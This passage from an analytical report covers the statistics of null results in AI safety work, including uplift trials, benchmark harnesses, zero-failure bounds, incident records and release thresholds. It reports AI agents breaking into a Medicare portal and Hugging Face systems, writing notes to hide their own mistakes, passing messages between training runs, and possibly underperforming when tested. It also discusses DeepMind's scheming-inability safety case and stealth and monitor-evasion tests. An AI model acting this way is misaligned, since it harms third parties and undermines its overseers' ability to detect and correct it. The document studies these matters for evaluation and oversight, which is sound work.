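The same interviewee said that a study, to be feasible, has to specify one way of causing harm, or a few steps of it. Finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on routes or steps that nobody studied. The Active Site trial, for example, did not test whether AI helps people obtain a laboratory and materials, because it supplied both, or whether AI helps them combine the tasks into a single project.

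This gap matters more for misuse than for the average time savings in METR's developer experiments. Developers do many tasks, so a large benefit from AI on one of them raises the average only a little. But an attacker can choose a route, and would have reason to choose the one where AI helps most. Even a precise finding of no uplift on four routes would offer little reassurance if AI tripled the chance of success on a fifth.

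The interviews can't show how common any of these problems are, because Paskov and colleagues approached only 53 people, found many of them through recommendations, and spoke to just one person from an AI company. Two of the Active Site trial's researchers also co-wrote the interview study. But the argument about untested routes is a matter of logic, so it doesn't depend on how many people made it.

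### Should uplift studies test hypotheses?

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal hypothesis tests make sense for uplift studies. They ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Five used an OpenAI model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, or three and two counting only people whose product passed a final laboratory test.

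With five people in each group, one group would need at least four more successes than the other for the difference to be statistically significant, even in a one-sided test. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift.

More broadly, the researchers argue that people differ too much in ability and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a test to give a dependable yes or no. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how AI changes their work. In early sessions, for example, they noticed that an AI model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a comparison of success rates would not have revealed.

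Random assignment and a large enough sample can deal with variation between people, so that variation is not a good reason to give up on comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody uses uplift studies for go-or-no-go decisions, but Paskov and colleagues report that these studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing models. Anyone making such decisions needs to know how much AI helps, as well as how it helps.

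Their advice on choosing a task could make null results less informative. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift will stand out. This works if AI helps many people finish, but otherwise hardly anyone in either group succeeds, and the resulting interval is as wide as Active Site's. They also recommend dividing the work into separate segments that everyone attempts, which would avoid much of this problem.

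*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, including calculating the sample size in advance, reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, monitoring whether the control group uses AI, and considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect. For new claims that AI has an effect, it recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

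A strict significance threshold prevents premature claims that AI makes workers more productive, but in a study of dangerous capabilities it makes real uplift easier to miss. Under the stricter threshold, the Active Site trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds would have fallen from 36% to about 10% or less. Researchers can compensate by recruiting nearly twice as many people, but few can afford to. The guidelines advise against dividing results into significant and non-significant, which should reduce the harm if readers follow that advice too. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

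The STREAM standard covers sets of test questions, but McCaslin and colleagues add preliminary advice on uplift studies. They recommend that researchers explain whom the participants represent, how the study guarded against contamination, and what it had enough power to show. This advice is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since a researcher can observe participants closely and report an interval.

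Under the standard, developers should also state which results on test questions, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they decided this beforehand. Uplift studies would benefit from the same rule. Active Site's researchers specified the effect they hoped to detect, but not the largest uplift they would consider harmless. If they had set that limit at a ratio of 1.5, they could have calculated from their own planning figures that 153 people were too few to rule out an uplift of that size, even if 19% of the internet group had finished, as they expected.

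## What it means when tests or incident records of an AI system show nothing

Unlike uplift studies, most capability evaluations have no control group. Evaluators give the system a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how often it succeeds. This is much cheaper than a laboratory trial with 153 novices, and evaluators can repeat it for every new model. If the system succeeds, it can do the task, unless it cheated or someone scored it wrongly. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may be incapable or something in the test may have stopped it.

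### When the test causes the failure

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. Models must work out the rules and goals by playing, and they score higher the fewer moves they need compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each position and relays its moves.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also discarded the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates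 that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these changes.

A reader of the official results could easily have concluded that these models could not learn that game. Repeating the test would not have corrected the mistake, because every attempt had the same fault. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the official test also understated what ordinary customers could get from the model.

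OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the test for a low score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar gap with a newer model on a separate, semi-private set of games. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The gap was at least 35 points at every setting for how much the model reasons before it moves.

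| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7% (about $19,000 versus $26,000), so a user would not need unusual resources to get the better performance.

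ARC Prize reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, so the models can be compared fairly. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs the higher score, because anyone who misuses the model can choose the set-up that works best. Evaluators call the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance elicitation. Poor elicitation biases results in a known direction, making a model look less capable than it is, so it is a reason to doubt failures but not successes.

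### Zero successes in n attempts

Even with good elicitation, a model that succeeds only occasionally could fail every attempt by chance. The evaluator therefore needs an upper bound on the model's success rate.

If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. With any higher success rate, n failures in a row would be even less likely. So

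(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit has a simpler approximation when n is large. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

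Even at the lower limits on its success rate, a model can be dangerous if users can keep trying. A model whose true success rate is at the limit set by n failures has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another n attempts. After a hundred failures, for example, it could still have a 95% chance of succeeding for someone who tried a hundred more times. To exclude a success rate of one in a million, an evaluator would need three million failures.

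The same formula applies when the "success" being counted is bad behaviour. After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Sol's result is a positive control because it shows that the test can provoke the behaviour. The upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of runs. It would be 5.8% after 50 runs and 0.3% after 1,000. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but a rate of 5.8% would still mean about 5,800 cases in 100,000 such tasks.

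The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 attempts at each of five tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at any given task. The 100 attempts then give only five independent results, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can do is 45% instead of 3%.

Agents can also influence one another. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes six cases of model misbehavior that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, models used an internal software system to pass messages between separate training runs. OpenAI acknowledged that this can undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. If agents in a test read one another's notes and all adopt the same mistaken approach, a hundred failures may provide little more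 evidence than one.

The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that fails to break into a hundred well-defended practice networks might still break into a poorly maintained one.

The last assumption is that the model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere, and running more attempts does very little to check this. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can't do a task at all or would succeed one time in ten under good conditions. If she is sure the test is sound, 20 failures favour the first possibility by about eight to one, because a capable model would fail all 20 only 12% of the time. But if she thinks there is a 30% chance that a fault in the set-up makes success impossible, a capable model would fail all 20 about 39% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12), and the ratio falls to 2.6. No number of further failures could raise it above 3.3 (1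 ÷ 0.3). To do better, she has to make a fault less likely, for example by trying several set-ups or including a task she knows the model can do.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

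### A safety case built on failed tests

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need enough stealth to act unnoticed as well as the most skilled people can. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it has relevant information about itself and how people are using it, and can exploit that information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities, and DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one.

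This structure is sensible because DeepMind needed only one of the abilities to be missing, and did not have to show that the model had good intentions, which nobody knows how to do reliably. If DeepMind had a 20% chance of being wrong about each ability and the errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 4%. But the errors may not be independent, because poor elicitation that hid one ability could well have hidden the other. In the worst case, the chance of being wrong about both would be 20%.

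A team of six outside reviewers then examined the argument over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for stating its reasoning openly, designing thoughtful tests and publishing them. But they regard the test results as lower bounds on what the model can do. They consider failure on the stealth tests to be evidence that the model lacks some of the skills that make up stealth, but not decisive evidence that it would be unable to scheme in real use.

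They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to complete a cover-up from start to finish, and in the other it had to get past a monitoring system. A third test required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it through poor planning and still be good at concealment. The remaining two had similar problems, and one of these measured persuasion more than stealth.

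The reviewers count the 11 tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model had to notice that it could finish the task only by changing a configuration file. By the zero-count formula, a model that failed 11 independent tasks, drawn at random from all the relevant ones, might still be able to do up to 24% of the relevant tasks. With three tasks, the limit is 63%.

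Almost all the tests also ran in a single session and mainly examined the model by itself. In real use, a model may have tools, stored notes and documents about the organisation it works in. These could supply knowledge that the model did not show in the tests, much as a better harness supplied the memory that GPT-5.6 Sol needed.

Barrett and colleagues used likelihood-ratio reasoning to grade the evidence, but gave no numbers in their main findings because the probabilities would be highly subjective and several of the tests overlap. For both abilities, they rated the evidence as moderate support for the claim that the model can't reliably do what the tests required, and weak support for the claim that the model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment.

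The grades for the two abilities could arguably differ more. A null result is better evidence against a large effect than a small one, and likewise better evidence against a strong ability than a weak one. DeepMind set a high bar for stealth, and a model with the stealth of the most skilled people should have done much better on the two strongest tests. For situational awareness, DeepMind set the bar at only a "basic" level, and a model at that level could still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Since DeepMind needs only one ability to be missing, its case depends mostly on the stealth results.

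It also depends on the premise that a model would need so much stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled. The reviewers reply with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour.

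The CrowdStrike example is a good one because it shows that a single change can do enormous damage before anyone has time to respond. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate, hidden action. However, DeepMind worded its headline claim broadly enough to cover other harms too.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. It had anticipated several of the objections in its original safety case. It acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that poor elicitation could make negative results only lower bounds on the model's capabilities, that it had few human results for comparison, and that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people. It argued that its conclusion would still hold for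 the near future, and limited it to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind listed these risks without estimating them or explaining why they were acceptable.

How much this matters depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it as grounds for deploying a system, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or only as research. They say safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. No AI developer could show this by testing alone, because it would take about three billion failed attempts, and the reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and not just DeepMind's work. The safety case is useful research because it gives real evidence that the model lacks one demanding ability, but it would rely too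 heavily on a few tests representing the real world well if it were the main reason to deploy a model widely.

### Zero recorded incidents

Once people are using a system, its developer can point to a safety record with no incidents. This is also a null result, but an incident has to happen and someone has to notice it before it can appear in the record.

Suppose incidents happen at a rate r per use, people use the system T times, and the developer detects a share d of the incidents. The expected number of recorded incidents is r × d × T. If incidents are rare and independent, the probability of recording none is e^(−rdT). Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit:

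r = 3 ÷ (d × T)

The table applies this to a million uses with no recorded incidents.

| Share of incidents detected | Upper limit per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3 |
| Half | 0.6 |
| One in ten | 3 |
| One in a hundred | 30 |

The developer usually knows the number of uses, T, but not the share of incidents that monitoring catches, d. The record can't be used to estimate d, because it would be empty if the system were perfectly safe or if nobody were looking. The developer can estimate d by staging incidents without telling the monitoring staff, then counting how many they find. It can also have reviewers check a random sample of uses closely enough to catch every incident. If they check 10,000 uses and find none, the upper limit on the incident rate is 30 per 100,000 uses. A clean record from a million uses gives the same limit when monitoring catches one incident in a hundred.

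Differences in d can also distort comparisons between systems. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring found that GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes telling itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries checked from its training. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27%. The true rate may be eight times lower for Astra, but if the monitoring caught every such note by Sol and only one in eight by Astra, the true rates would be the same. These percentages are still more informative than a list of incidents, because they have a denominator. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports OpenAI's caution that the six cases it disclosed do not measure how often its models misbehave.

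T should include only uses in which the incident could have happened. Millions of ordinary conversations provide almost no evidence about what an agent with internet access will do when a website blocks its requests.

### Late detection and late disclosure

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

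OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. A search of OpenAI's records on 1 August for break-ins to government websites would not have found this one.

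From 12 August the problem was late disclosure. OpenAI's records now showed the breach, but no records visible to outsiders did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some delay of this kind is reasonable, because a company that reports too early can raise a false alarm, and publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps other attackers. Part of the delay also arose because OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

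The two delays can vary greatly between incidents. Mediafax gives the dates when two of OpenAI's six other cases occurred, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered them.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | OpenAI knew | Public announcement | Days to detect | Days from detection to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model used an access key that someone had left exposed online | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | 10 | 114 |
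| An agent broke into the Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August | 24 September | 54 | 43 |
| A model added unrelated instructions to its own work summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | 22 | 38 |

The table includes only the incidents that OpenAI found and announced. Incidents it has not yet found have longer delays, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it is.

For someone outside the company, d is the share of incidents that the developer has both detected and disclosed. If the developer has detected half of all incidents and disclosed half of those, d is a quarter, and the upper limit is four times as high as it would be with a complete record. The developer knows what it has not disclosed, so it can use the lower limit that its own records support. It therefore has reason to check a claim of "no known incidents" against those records before repeating it in public.

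Incidents can also stay out of a public record because of how a company classifies them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents were posting messages to one another on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Outside researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI detected the problem but did not announce it. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenAI saw the episode as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented. OpenAI treated a different incident as a security breach and disclosed it the next day. The company also said that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour.

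The company has since tried to set one. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI now plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days of judging them ready for disclosure, and those that need a closer look within 12. Cases that involve other organisations can take longer, so these deadlines might not have applied to the Medicare breach. The deadlines also don't cover the time before anyone notices an incident.

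Old records can hide the delay between when an incident happens and when it is recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the Medicare breach under 18 June, the date of the event in American time, but nobody could have found it there before September. To learn how quickly a record fills up, a researcher needs the date each entry was added as well as the date of the incident.

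Until then, the safest approach is to leave recent uses out of T. Suppose a system has had a million uses, spread evenly over ten months, and incidents usually take up to two months to come to light. Only about 800,000 of those uses are old enough to count, which raises the limit from 0.3 to about 0.4 per 100,000 even if the developer eventually detects every incident. If the same system had come out only six weeks ago, a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety, no matter how many people had used it.

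## What a null result should be allowed to decide

Two people can agree on what a null result shows and still disagree about what to do. Both may think a product has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but one would release it and the other wouldn't. They may disagree about how bad the harm would be, or how much the benefit is worth.

### The same evidence, different decisions

Suppose a company's staff think there is a 10% chance that their new AI system gives dangerous help to criminals, and a study then finds no such effect. The null result divides the prior odds of danger, 1 to 9, by its likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.6, which is typical of a weak design, the odds become 1 to 14.4, a probability of 6.5%. With a ratio of 20, they become 1 to 180, or 0.6%.

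If the company cares only about average outcomes, it should release the system when

probability of danger × harm if dangerous < benefit

| Harm as a multiple of the benefit | No study (10%) | Null result, ratio 1.6 (6.5%) | Null result, ratio 20 (0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Release | Release | Release |
| 12 | Withhold | Release | Release |
| 100 | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 1,000 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

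The weak null result changes the decision only if the harm is between 10 and about 15 times the benefit, while the strong one changes it if the harm is between 10 and about 181 times the benefit. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the company needs a ratio above 111 to justify release. The evaluator's ratio could never exceed 3.3 because her test set-up might be faulty, so her null result can't justify release if the harm is more than 31 times the benefit.

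### Acting as if there is no effect

Many people skip this calculation and act as if there is no effect until a study finds one. The best argument for this rule is that if developers had to disprove every suggested harm, critics could block any product just by suggesting new ones. The rule also works well enough when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

Its weakness is that it treats a study with little chance of detecting any effect the same as one that would have detected even a small effect. Cain and Watts warned in 1970, in a passage Barnow quotes, that data consistent with zero effect may "be equally consistent with a hypothesis embodying a miraculously high effect." The Active Site trial is a recent example, since its main result is compatible with AI more than doubling novices' success rate.

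Barnow wrote that people who want to abandon a programme because its effect is not "significant" are rarely right. If the estimated effect is large enough to be worth having, he recommended a better evaluation, with more children or more accurate measurements. He also thought the decision to dismiss an estimate should depend on the consequences of being wrong rather than on an arbitrary significance level.

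He did not apply this consistently, since he also wrote that the evaluator's work is done if the estimate is zero or negative. But his own formula for bias shows that the estimate can be zero even when there is a real gain.

The rule also creates a bad incentive in safety studies. An AI developer who wants to release a model benefits from a null result, which a small or careless study is more likely to produce. Supporters of a school programme, by contrast, want a significant result, so they have a reason to pay for a large and careful study.

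### Requiring proof that the study could have found a difference

Drug regulators have dealt with this incentive for decades. Companies often test a new drug against an existing one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. If many patients in such a trial stop taking their pills, the two drugs will look alike even if one is useless.

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which European, Japanese and American regulators developed with others, therefore requires more than similar results. The company also needs evidence that the trial could have distinguished an effective drug from a less effective one. For that, similar past trials must have regularly detected the effects of drugs that work, and the company must have run the new trial well, with similar patients and few dropouts. The guidance isn't legally binding, but EMA,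 the European medicines regulator, tells companies in a draft guideline to follow it for this kind of trial.

The margin also has a limit. If the existing drug reliably cures at least 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo, the margin can't be more than 10 points, because a new drug that is 10 points worse might do nothing. For conditions such as depression and anxiety, drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. Nobody can set a reliable margin for these conditions, so the company has to show that its drug is better than the comparison treatment.

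The FDA applies the same reasoning to safety. When a company reports that a drug caused no more side effects than a placebo, the FDA needs to know whether the trial could have shown a difference.

Uplift trials in biology are too new to have much of a track record. Researchers could partly make up for this by adding a positive control, such as a third group taught by an experienced biologist.

Some people would go further and withhold a product until a study has ruled out a harmful effect. This makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible, because a company can correct an unnecessary delay by releasing the product later. It also puts the cost of testing on the company that created the risk and stands to profit from the product.

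But the standard may be impossible to meet. At the success rates in the Active Site trial, researchers would need about 1,350 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding a 1.5-fold uplift if AI had no effect. They would need about 6,700 per group to exclude a 1.2-fold uplift. The trial had fewer than 80 per group. By the time anyone finished such a large study, newer models would have replaced the ones it tested.

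EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, made a related complaint about the FDA's approach to "no worse" trials, warning that it could keep effective drugs off the market. It pointed out that the same data can show that a drug is both inferior and "no worse", which happens when the whole confidence interval is on the unfavourable side of zero but inside the margin. Both findings can be true, because the drug may be worse by too little to matter, although EFSPI considers them logically inconsistent. The FDA notes that a less effective drug can still be useful if it is safer.

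### Weighing the costs

Policymakers who weigh costs against benefits don't need a fixed burden of proof. Barnow argued that they should ask whether a programme is worth funding instead of whether it works. If Head Start costs $1,500 per child, they have to decide whether the gains are worth $1,500. In his hypothetical example, spending $1,000 on Head Start raises a test score by one point, while spending it on kindergarten raises the score by 2.5 points. A government with those figures might choose kindergarten even if it were sure that Head Start worked.

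The two stricter rules then look like shortcuts. Acting as if there is no effect is about right when the possible harm is small compared with the benefit. When the possible harm is very large, it is about right to withhold the intervention until a study rules that harm out.

This calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. The 10% in the example is a guess, and a company that profits from a release can easily guess low. A regulator can partly get around this by calculating how low the probability of danger would have to be to justify release. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, a null result with a ratio of 1.6 justifies release only if that probability was below 0.16% before the study. With a ratio of 20, it had to be below about 2%. The company can then try to defend that figure. This helps less with catastrophes that might be a million times worse than the benefit, because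 the decision then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

Companies also have options besides releasing or withholding, such as releasing with safeguards. Suppose the harm is 100 times the benefit, and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm but reduce the benefit by 5%. The table gives the average outcome, with the full benefit counted as 1.

| Evidence | Withhold | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards |
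|---|---|---|---|
| Null result, ratio 1.6 | 0 | −5.5 | 0.3 |
| Null result, ratio 20 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

After the weak null result, releasing the system is worthwhile only with the safeguards. After the strong one, the company could justify releasing it without them, but keeping them is still the best choice. It should drop them only if the ratio is above about 200. A company can therefore be right to treat its system as dangerous even if it believes the system is probably harmless.

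### Precautionary ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI has done roughly this. It applies extra safeguards to models it rates "High" for dangerous capabilities, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users, could do this, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway.

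On 350 questions about solving problems in a virology lab, the agent did no better than earlier models. But on ten questions that required a literature search, it got four right, while o3, an earlier model, averaged 1.5. The testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which makes the gap look larger than it is. OpenAI treated such results as lower bounds on what the model could do. It also reasoned that several minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold. This is a sensible response to the "boiling frog" problem in uplift studies.

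The rating didn't stop the release. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) announced the first precautionary High rating in cybersecurity. Before OpenAI would consider a model High, it had to pass three tests, which covered difficult hacking challenges, attacks on a simulated network, and consistency in finding flaws in web applications. Passing all three did not prove that a model was High. Earlier models had each failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out a High rating.

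The failures of earlier models were also null results, and at least one may have been weak. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. But on OpenAI's consistency test, GPT-5.2-Codex and its successor scored 87% and 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance.

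OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the new model as "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI says only that it could not rule out that the model reaches that level. The safeguards would be the same either way, but someone reading only Altman's post would think that OpenAI had demonstrated the capability.

With Astra, more evidence did settle the question. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model at this level can, for example, attack well-protected systems in new ways when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

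Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. This was direct evidence of a dangerous ability, and OpenAI had no such evidence for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening security, people inside the company would have used a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for those weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections.

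### A threshold that Anthropic says its model has not reached

Anthropic also separates its ratings from some of its precautions. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher one covers help with developing new weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, does not reach the higher threshold. Anthropic still gave it broader safeguards than Claude Opus 5, and those safeguards also restrict some potentially beneficial biology research.

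The caution seems justified because Anthropic has been unsure about similar models. It called its finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

A finding that a model has not reached a threshold depends on where the company sets that threshold, just as an equivalence claim depends on the margin. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups develop new weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition, so some of these models might have met the old one.

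According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic considers the threshold's new wording a clarification, not a substantive change. The wording appeared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not change the threshold after testing Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

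Anthropic has extended the finding to smaller models, reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are less capable overall than Opus 5.5, so they can't have reached the threshold either. For Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, it ran only automated chemical and biological tests, without human experts or participants. Relying on the comparison saves time and is probably safe when the gap in capability is large, but a model can be weaker overall and stronger at one task. Haiku 5.5 beat two larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

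### What caution costs

Safeguards also get in the way of harmless work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Only a small group of testers initially got access for advanced security work. Others who wanted to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems had to wait, and attackers could keep exploiting those flaws in the meantime.

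Waiting for a better study can also reduce the benefit that would justify a release. For the system whose harm would be 100 times its benefit, a null result with a ratio of 20 leaves an expected harm of 0.55, compared with a benefit of 1. If competitors or newer models make half of that benefit irrelevant during the study, the remaining 0.5 is less than the expected harm. The company would then be right to withhold the system both before and after the study, even though the study went as well as hoped.
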